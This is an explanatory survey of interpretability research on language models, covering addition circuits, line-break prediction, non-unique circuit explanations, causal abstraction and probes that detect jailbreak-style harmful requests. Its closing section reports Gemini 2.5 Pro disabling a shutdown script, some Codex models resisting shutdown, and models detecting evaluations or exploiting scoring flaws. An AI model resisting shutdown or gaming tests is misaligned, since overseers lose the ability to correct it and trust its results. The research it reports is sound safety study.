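Language models learn to add while learning to predict text, and they may use the same mechanisms in many other settings. Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other handles the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activating features for answers ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95.

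This works because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the last digit determines the answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached its answer, it described the carrying method taught in schools, which neither path uses.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts that contained no explicit sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's numbering began in 1960, so volume 36 was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is strong evidence that the model uses the feature to calculate a last digit, and does not merely recognise the text of sums.

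In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied the open models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and accuracy ranged from 77% for Pythia to 98% for Llama. They found that the models represent a number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 36 is at 6 on the circle of ten and at 1 on the circle of five. The researchers call the combined shape a helix.

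"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing its activations for that number with the values the helix formula gave for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when the replacements were the model's real activations for the right number. A formula with equally many terms but no circles raised it by only 3.1. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did less well than a general statistical summary of the activations, so it may not capture everything the model represents about numbers.

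Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by rotation, somewhat like Nanda and colleagues' network. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the end of the prompt, the next few layers build a helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that builds the sum's helix, but they suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities as Nanda and colleagues' network.

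In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons and reached a different conclusion. They examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, mainly the smaller one, and also included subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons in each of the smaller Llama's later layers were enough for most of its arithmetic. Many followed a rule that a person could describe. For example, one responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and made those answers more likely. The problem 226 − 68 activates this neuron and others with different rules, and their small contributions add up to favour 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

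The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons by the type of rule they followed, then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems that a rule covered fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and by less on other problems. When they switched off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a given problem, accuracy fell much further. This is good evidence that the rules matter. However, the researchers chose the types themselves and counted a neuron as following a rule if the match exceeded 60%. They acknowledge that the model's own categories may differ from theirs.

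The two papers' results are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds when the first number is even follows a rule, in Nikankin and colleagues' terms, but it also responds to the number's position on a circle that repeats every 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted repeating waves of this kind to the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons, and the fitted values gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. Claude's paths similarly combine simple rules about size and last digits.

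Researchers still disagree about whether a model first represents the sum and then gets the answer from it, or whether many separate rules contribute to the answer directly. Both could be true if the later rules use a shared representation of the sum. The evidence from GPT-J fits this, since neurons in its later layers depend mostly on the sum. But nobody has shown how the model builds that representation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

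Nikankin and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean a robust general method such as column addition. Marr's middle level requires only a representation and a procedure that turns input into output. A bag of heuristics, in which many rules vote for an answer, meets that requirement, so it is an explanation at the algorithmic level, though it may be long and untidy, like Marr's Type 2 theories.

### Whether weights or chips are the implementation

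Some findings fit the critics' description. Researchers found a small circuit in Llama 3 8B that is enough for adding three numbers, but did not establish what its individual components do. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), researchers who needed to know what 10 components do had to work it out by hand. The table compares this circuit with the other findings about addition.

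| Finding | Representation and steps | Place in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Rotation at five frequencies | Attention and neurons combine the angles, and output weights score the answers |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | An estimate of size alongside a calculation of the last digit | Features from a transcoder that approximates the model's neurons |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Numbers on a helix, with the central step still unexplained | In GPT-J, layers 14–18 build the sum and layers 19–27 read it |
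| Nikankin and colleagues | Many simple rules that vote | About 200 neurons in each later layer |
| Circuit for three numbers | Not established for individual components | Attention heads and layers |

The middle column describes the network at Marr's algorithmic level, and this description is the main result of most of this work. Ku and colleagues' classification therefore places these findings at too low a level. The table omits the computational level because nobody discovered it by examining these networks. Nanda and colleagues, for example, chose the function that their network was trained to compute.

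Mathematicians also already knew why waves suit addition with remainders. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if each number *x* becomes a point on a circle, written e^(2πi*kx*/*p*), then adding *c* to *x* rotates the point by the same amount wherever it started. A few rotations can therefore replace a table with an entry for every pair of numbers. This explanation is part of what Marr wanted to know about a computation, but it comes from mathematics rather than from the weights. The weights showed that training had found a method of this kind.

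It is less clear whether the right-hand column should count as "implementational". Marr's lowest level concerns how an algorithm is physically realised, and an artificial neuron is a quantity in a program. Nanda and colleagues' account would still be true if engineers ran the same weights on different chips, or if a patient person did the calculations on paper. On this strict reading, only the chips, or the person with the paper, belong to the implementational level, and interpretability research hardly studies it. A looser reading also seems natural, in which artificial neurons and weights have the same status as neurons and synapses, the physical parts of a brain.

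The strict reading is incomplete, though, because different weights can also carry out the same steps. The network in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) receives pictures representing two numbers and generates a picture representing their sum. It too combines sines and cosines. The individual terms appear in its attention layer, and their products appear in the next layer. Weights therefore implement rotation much as chips implement weights.

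McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, make a similar distinction within software. They compare their proposal to a standard graph search method, which programmers can write in several ways, producing quite different machine code. Their abstract algorithm for modular addition narrows down the possible answers. As an exact example, suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 fits both. McCracken and colleagues argue that groups of neurons with different frequencies do this approximately, and that several networks earlier researchers had interpreted differently all follow this template.

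Marr's three levels have no obvious place for neurons that approximate an integral. They are more specific than the steps of rotation but still not physical. Like adders, they would fit better at the level of mechanisms in the 1976 scheme. Calling them "implementational" is mostly harmless if the word means "how the network carries out this step", but it is misleading when critics use it to suggest that researchers have learned nothing about the steps themselves.

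### Deciding where to break a line

Addition is an easy test for interpretability because researchers could recognise the mathematics. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) chose a task with no textbook method. In many documents, every line stays within a fixed width, so a language model that predicts the text must also predict where lines end. A person can see the edge of the page, but a model receives only a series of tokens, which aren't labelled with their character counts.

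The researchers stated what the task requires before describing the mechanism. The model has to count the characters on the current line, work out the line width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In one example, lines can hold 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so Claude 3.5 Haiku starts a new line.

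Attribution graphs showed that Haiku detects the approaching edge of a line by, roughly, comparing its character count with the line width. One family of ten features tracks the position in the line, with one feature active between about 35 and 55 characters and the next between about 45 and 65. Together they trace a curve in a six-dimensional space. Haiku represents line width with a similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that they line up when the count is slightly below the width, which signals that the edge is near. Several heads do this at different distances from the edge, and their combined output estimates the remaining distance more precisely than any one head could.

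Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place where the line should break above one where it should not 91% of the time.

The researchers tested the account by replacing the activations for the current count with average activations for other counts, which changed whether Haiku started a new line. They also found that some of the heads that attend to the start of a line respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the other 180 pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect.

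The researchers knew before they studied the circuit that lines are broken because pages and screens have edges. They also supplied the division of the task into counting, subtracting and comparing. But this knowledge was not enough to find the mechanism. They first searched the activations directly for quantities they expected, and made little progress. They had not separated the line's width from the current count, and did not expect the width to be stored only at the line breaks. They corrected both mistakes by studying the features. Even then, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only after testing them on text they had wrapped at known widths.

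The circuit also prompted a new explanation of why the counts form curves. If the model represented up to 150 counts along a single line, neighbouring counts would be hard to distinguish unless the largest activations were enormous. Giving every count its own dimension would use too many dimensions. A curve through a few dimensions is a compromise, and Gurnee and colleagues showed mathematically that ripples like the ones they had observed are close to the best one. A curve also lets the model compare two counts by rotating one, which a straight line does not. This explains why the representation suits the network's limits, whereas the "why" at Marr's computational level concerns the task itself.

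These results come from one model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same setup to open models and found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

A computational theory could help explain how Haiku works out the width from several earlier lines, which the researchers left open. Each line break shows that the words on the line fitted and the next word did not. One of the researchers' sample texts is the Gettysburg Address, wrapped to 40 characters. Its first line has 34 characters, and the next word, "fathers", would have brought it to 42, so the width must be between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters, and the next word, "a", would have brought it to 42. After two lines, an ideal reader would know that the width was 40 or 41.

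Haiku predicts line breaks well by the third line, about when an ideal reader could. But Gurnee and colleagues did not establish whether it combines the clues as an ideal reader would. They suggest that it might use the length of the longest line so far, or an average line length that favours recent lines. After a few fuller lines, a line that ends early because the next word is very long would lower the average but not change the longest length, so researchers could use such lines to tell the two methods apart.

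## Whether weights and activations determine a unique algorithm

Further experiments might show how Haiku computes the width of a line. It is less clear whether knowing everything about a system's parts always leads to a single account of what the system does. Marr doubted that someone who probed single elements of an ordinary computer would figure out what those elements were doing, and two researchers later tried something very similar.

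### A microprocessor as a test case

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had mapped the chip's 3,510 transistors and their connections from microscope photographs, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor while the simulated chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They could also check their conclusions, because engineers already know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers.

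In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Each of the 186 transistors in the second row belongs to a simple part, such as an adder, that any program can use. A neuroscientist who found that damage to one brain area abolished one behaviour might conclude that the area was specialised for it, but the same reasoning would wrongly treat some of these transistors as specialised for *Donkey Kong* and others for *Space Invaders*. The pattern gives some information about which parts those three games needed while starting up, and would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

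Other methods also found clear patterns that explained little. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. When they reduced the whole chip's activity to six components, some matched the chip's clock and its memory read-write signal. Both signals are real, but finding them does not explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

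Jonas and Kording thought the aim was sound and blamed the methods. They thought the transistor experiment would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, so that it repeated a single operation. Theory would also have helped, since someone who knew that the chip contained adders could have looked for them. Interpretability researchers often have both advantages. When Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from their network for modular addition, they were testing an algorithm they had already proposed, which predicted which removals should harm performance. Jonas and Kording had instead hoped to find an explanation through their experiment.

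### Clock and Pizza

Unlike the chip, a trained network has no designer who could confirm an explanation. Networks trained on the same task may also solve it differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, and others used a method they call the Pizza.

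Both methods place the numbers around a circle. The Clock multiplies sines and cosines to add the two angles. The Pizza finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and gets the answer from its direction. On a clock face, 2 and 4 add up to 6, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 3. The midpoint of 1 and 5 also lies towards 3, but closer to the centre. The sum of 8 and 10 is 18, which is also 6 on a clock, and their midpoint lies towards 9, opposite 3. All pairs that add up to 6 have midpoints on the line from 3 to 9. Every other answer has its own line through the centre, and the points nearest to each line form two opposite pizza slices.

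The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, so the method can't tell that the first pair adds up to 6 and the second to 8. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks reduce the problem by using several circles with different frequencies, so numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are not nearly opposite on another.

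The two methods give different scores to a possible answer *c*:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the clock face, this distance is 0.87 for 2 and 4, 0.5 for 1 and 5, and zero for 12 and 6. This suggests a way to tell the methods apart without tracing the network's connections. The score of the right answer should depend on the difference between the two inputs in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network.

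Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance, which compares how much the right answer's score varies among input pairs with the same difference with how much it varies among all pairs. A low value suggests that the network uses the Pizza. Their second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to a slight change in each input's representation. The two responses should match in the Pizza, which treats the inputs alike by taking their midpoint, and generally differ in the Clock, which multiplies them.

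| | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |

A direct comparison with the formulas supported the same conclusion. When the researchers restricted the Pizza network to one of its main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

The architecture strongly affected which method a network learned. Zhong and colleagues added a setting that controlled how far attention could vary with the input. Networks with little of this flexibility tended to learn the Pizza, and as flexibility increased, the learned method changed fairly abruptly to the Clock. Many networks learned neither method. Of the one-layer transformers that mastered the task, only 34% arranged the numbers in clear circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those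 with two to four layers. The researchers left most of the other methods for later study.

So a task and its training data do not determine an algorithm, but people who could examine the network could tell typical Clocks from typical Pizzas with two measurements.

The Clock and the Pizza can correctly be described as two algorithms or as one, depending on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks follow one abstract template. When they rescaled the neurons' waves to a common frequency, neurons from a Clock, a Pizza and a network without attention looked much the same. In all three kinds of network, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as expected from their theory.

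### Several explanations of one network

It would be more troubling if a single network had several explanations that passed the same tests, even with every weight known. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) summarises their results as showing that explanations were generally not unique, since several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and one circuit could have several interpretations.

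A made-up network with four neurons shows how this can happen. It decides whether two pixels, *x* and *y*, are different, where black is 0 and white is 1. The network calculates *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ − 2*h*₄ and answers "different" if the total is above 0.5.

| *x*, *y* | *h*₁ = max(0, *x* − *y*) | *h*₂ = max(0, *y* − *x*) | *h*₃ = *x* + *y* | *h*₄ = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
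| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 15 groups that the four neurons can form, six give the right answer for every input on their own. The two smallest share no neurons. One consists of *h*₁ and *h*₂, which detect whether either pixel is brighter than the other, and the other consists of *h*₃ and *h*₄, which add up the brightness and cancel the result if both pixels are white. Each is a perfect circuit by the usual standards, and because they are the same size, we can't choose between them by preferring smaller circuits.

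The second circuit also has more than one interpretation. Its neuron *h*₃ could be a count of white pixels or a signal that at least one pixel is white, and either interpretation correctly explains the circuit's answers.

Removing neurons one at a time does not identify a unique algorithm. Only removing *h*₄ causes an error, so *h*₄ looks essential, but the first circuit works perfectly without it. *Position* (2026), which examines the assumptions behind interpretability claims, warns about related problems with activation patching, in which researchers replace some activations with those from another input. Researchers who draw conclusions from patching assume, often without saying so, that the circuit includes every path that affects the behaviour and that the replacement does not activate a dormant parallel circuit.

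The made-up network is small enough that we can include all four neurons in the explanation and conclude that the network uses both methods. In a language model, however, a circuit is meant to leave out most of the network, and different ways of choosing what to leave out may give different explanations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that anyone who claims to have found the algorithm a network really uses needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, many incompatible circuits remained even after selection for both accuracy and small size. The paper also gives an example in which a symmetry of the model swaps its two smallest explanations, so no general preference for simplicity can choose between them. People who judge an explanation only by its usefulness for a particular job don't need to identify a unique one, as long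 as any of the candidates would work.

Work on larger models suggests that non-uniqueness is a real problem, but more so in some cases than in others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that alternative circuits are common when a model has low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence is high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers must make in a circuit analysis, keeping each within defensible limits, and found that the resulting circuits changed. These circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so it would be wrong to treat them as different descriptions of the same mechanism.

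### Causal abstraction

The tests of the made-up network only checked whether a circuit gave the right answers. A stricter test also checks whether its intermediate steps match those of a proposed algorithm. Causal abstraction is the main formal version of this test. A researcher aligns each variable in the algorithm with part of the network, changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and compares the results. The algorithm describes the network if the results match for all such changes.

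Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as:

*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_*ω*(*i*))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, and *i* is a change to the network. The function *ω* translates that change into a corresponding change to the algorithm, and *τ* translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation means that running the changed network and translating the result gives the same values as running the changed algorithm.

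One example, slightly simplified here, has two pairs of inputs, each input being 0 or 1. The task is to say whether both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and then compares the results. The network has two neurons for each pair. For the first pair they are max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), which are both zero if the pair matches. The network outputs "yes" if the two neurons for the first pair have the same sum as the two for the second.

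Suppose the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no". The researcher replaces the activations of the first pair's neurons with those from a run in which the first pair was (0, 1). The corresponding change in the algorithm switches the first finding from "match" to "no match". Now neither pair matches, so the algorithm's answer is "yes". In the network, the first pair's neurons go from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Both sums are 1, and the network also answers "yes". The algorithm passes this test, which is called an interchange intervention. Researchers usually run many of these tests and report the percentage in which the algorithm and network agree.

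The result depends on which alignments researchers allow. Another algorithm for the same task checks the first pair, but works out the final answer directly from all four inputs without checking the second pair separately. Geiger and colleagues show that a suitable translation turns this algorithm into the first one, because the final answer and the finding about the first pair together determine the finding about the second. If researchers allow such translations, they cannot say that a network uses one of these algorithms and not the other.

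The information for one variable of an algorithm may be spread over many neurons, so in practice it is hard to avoid choosing an alignment map, which rewrites the activations so that each variable has its own place. Researchers train this map and usually require it to be linear, which here amounts to choosing new directions in the space of activations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

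Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes trivial if the map can be arbitrarily complex, because any algorithm that solves a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer keeps all the information about the input, that every layer can still lead to any output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are realistic for most networks. Roughly, the result holds because such a map can recover the whole input from the activations, work out what the chosen algorithm would do, and set the activations to values that produce the required answer, so the network only has to pass the information along.

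They then showed that maps like this can be learned. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two. They tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the models with 160 million and 410 million learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with models of every size before training, when their weights were still random.

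A test that a random network can pass is poor evidence about what a trained one has learned. With linear maps, by contrast, agreement for the largest model was close to perfect only after full training, and it rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive, but said they could not formally justify preferring linear maps. Some information in networks also appears to have a non-linear form, which a linear map could miss.

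The researchers' best clue came from testing the trained maps on names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. Agreement was low, although the maps had worked on new sentences. The proposed algorithm depends on the order of the names and not on which names they are, so an alignment that had captured it should also have worked on new names. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that prediction and generalisation are the best setting for studying which alignments to allow.

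Other researchers have tried to improve the test. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) follows the approach that Jonas and Kording recommended and evaluates measures of explanation on systems whose correct explanation is known. The results strongly supported causal abstraction, but only in versions that specify the distribution of inputs and interventions. The paper's own version gives a degree of error. This addresses a complaint in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) that under the standard definition an algorithm either is or is not an abstraction of a network, while real explanations are often partly right.

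### How hard it is to find a circuit

Researchers can list every candidate explanation only for tiny networks. A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible groups of neurons, so researchers need a method that avoids checking every group. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied when such a method could exist in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*.

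They proved that it is NP-complete to find a group of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input. A proposed group is easy to check by running it, but no known method finds one in a reasonable time for every large network. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder still, and even checking a proposal can be impractical. The gap between checking one input and checking all of them helps explain why some circuits look accurate on a test set and then fail on other inputs.

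The search for the smallest circuit that works remains difficult even if it is restricted to shallow networks or a somewhat larger circuit is accepted. Counting the circuits that work is also intractable in general, so researchers cannot expect a quick way to check whether the one they have found is unique.

Some easier problems are feasible to solve and still useful. One is finding all the neurons that respond strongly to every picture in one set and to none in another. Another is finding what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour on a given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. The researcher removes neurons one by one until the behaviour breaks, then puts the last one back.

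In the network that compares two pixels, the order of removal determines which explanation the researcher finds. Removing *h*₁, then *h*₂, then *h*₃ breaks the network at *h*₃, which leaves the circuit of *h*₃ and *h*₄. Removing *h*₃, then *h*₄, then *h*₁ breaks it at *h*₁, which leaves *h*₁ and *h*₂. Removing *h*₃ and then *h*₁ also breaks it at *h*₁, but leaves *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₄, although *h*₄ does nothing useful in that circuit. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular automated method, which also removes one component at a time, often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

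Hardness proofs of this kind concern the worst case. They show that no efficient method is likely to work for every network, but trained networks might be easier cases. Good solvers exist for some NP-complete problems, and researchers could translate the single-input version of circuit finding into a form those solvers accept. Some problems also become manageable if one quantity stays small. For example, checking whether a network still works after losing any few neurons from a short list of candidates is feasible. Adolfi and colleagues say that trained networks could in principle have a structure that makes general circuit finding easy, but that the evidence so far is against this, because current methods often find circuits that are inaccurate or larger than necessary.

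The proofs also assume a search with no hints. A good guess helps greatly with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Guesses can come from an analysis of the task or from a pattern in the network, such as the waves that first revealed the method for modular addition. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had obtained a result similar to that of the proofs for abstract models of brain circuits, and discussed what it means for the debate over whether to begin with a system's parts or its function.

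### What a computational theory would rule out

A computational theory cannot determine whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, because both add correctly and the reasons for wanting a sum are the same for both. We would expect this, given Marr's loose coupling between levels.

The theory can still rule out candidates by specifying which inputs an explanation must cover. In the task about Juana and Kristi, the names are arbitrary labels for two people, and the right answer depends only on who gives and who receives. A researcher who had written this down would routinely test an alignment on unfamiliar names, and would have rejected Sutter and colleagues' most flexible maps.

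The pixel network is a simpler case. Its two small circuits always agree on black and white pixels, so comparing their outputs on such pixels cannot distinguish them. But if the network's purpose is to find edges in photographs, the theory must also cover shades of grey. Suppose both pixels have a brightness of 0.5. The circuit of *h*₁ and *h*₂ gives a total of 0, which correctly means "same". The circuit of *h*₃ and *h*₄ gives 1, which means "different". The whole network also gives 1, the same error as the second circuit. The theory therefore lets us identify an error in the network and rule out the first circuit as its explanation.

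## What each level contributes to reliability and safety

People who rely on a network want to predict errors like the one on grey pixels, find their causes, repair them and, ideally, guarantee that they will not happen. Vision researchers had already demanded, among other things, that the failures of learned systems be predictable. These four needs do not all require the same kind of understanding, and some may require very little. Partly for this reason, two leading interpretability teams moved away from full reverse engineering between late 2025 and late 2026.

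### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped aiming to reverse engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems it thinks must be solved for artificial general intelligence to go well. Each project needs a long-term goal, which the team calls a North Star, and a proxy task, a measurable test on today's models. For example, the goal might be to stop future models behaving differently when they are being tested, and the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in one current model.

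One of the team's two main reasons was that models had become more interesting to study. Some could now detect when they were being evaluated, or exploited flaws in how their work was scored, so researchers could examine in real systems problems that had been mostly theoretical.

The other reason was disappointment with attempts at full reverse engineering, including the team's own. Dictionaries of features still left large errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one component of a network, others may compensate, so the experiment can understate what that component does. Models also increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, a process much more complicated than a single prediction.

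The team broadly thinks that a network has some clear structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. It thinks most successes so far have concerned the clear structure, and it is willing to leave the rest unexplained. This seems reasonable for explaining typical behaviour but riskier for rare failures, which could come from the tail.

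Google DeepMind described full reverse engineering as one bet among several and did not call for an end to it. It said that people should judge this work by the same practical tests as everything else.

### Detecting harmful requests without a theory

The change followed poor results with sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 developing. Researchers usually judged an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructed activations using few features, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for any particular purpose. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested autoencoders on a task that was useful in its own right, recognising harmful requests from users.

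The standard tool for this job is a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's activations:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Each *h* is an activation, each *w* is a weight that the probe learns from labelled examples, and *b* is a constant. A high score means the request is probably harmful.

The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts given to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts of unfamiliar kinds. Some of the test prompts were harmful requests combined with new jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

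Smith and colleagues found that an ordinary probe coped better with unfamiliar prompts than probes that used only a few autoencoder features. They had expected the reverse, because a probe with fewer features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. The ordinary probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time, even on the unfamiliar set. A probe that used a single feature could not fit its training examples, and one that used about 20 did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

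Part of the trouble was that the autoencoder lost information. The researchers also trained ordinary probes on its reconstructions. On familiar kinds of prompts, these probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On unfamiliar prompts they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the further training.

A single task might simply have suited ordinary probes, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) covers 113, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. For each task, the researchers chose the best of several methods on one set of examples and then measured its performance on another. When autoencoder probes were among the options, they chose these for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The autoencoders also gave no consistent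 advantage when examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. In eight further tests, the researchers changed the prompts, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, and ordinary probes generally performed better.

These results are strong evidence against using current sparse autoencoders to detect things people can already name. They are less informative about reverse engineering in general, which also covers mechanisms.

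They also support the view that useful detection needs no theory of the mechanism, since nobody had to know how Gemma represents harmful intent or what it does with that information. But someone still had to decide what to detect and provide labelled examples of it, which can go wrong. In an early version of Smith and colleagues' data, the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers noticed this because an autoencoder feature for question marks separated the two groups so well. This was their one clear success with autoencoders, although Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar faults in datasets.

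Google DeepMind similarly warns that a lie detector responding only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Recognising this weakness requires some idea of what deception is, which He and colleagues wanted researchers to work out before searching for circuits. So even a detector that uses no knowledge of the mechanism depends on an analysis at the computational level.

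A probe can flag a harmful request when a model receives it, but people want to know in advance which kinds of input will cause trouble. The clearest evidence that this is possible also comes from the computational level. McCoy and colleagues used the training objective to predict cipher errors they had not yet seen. Knowing an algorithm can yield predictions too. Gurnee and colleagues used such knowledge to disrupt line breaks by inserting "@@", but they had to find the circuit first.

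### Finding the cause of bad behaviour

In one Google DeepMind investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and told that the computer would shut down before it could finish them. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when it was asked to allow the shutdown.

When Gemini resisted shutdown, the researchers began by reading its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. Self-preservation was another possible explanation, but when they added that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. The confusion explanation belongs at the computational level because it concerns what the model was supposed to achieve, and the researchers found it without examining any activations. It may not apply to every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally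 resisted shutdown even with the clearer instructions.

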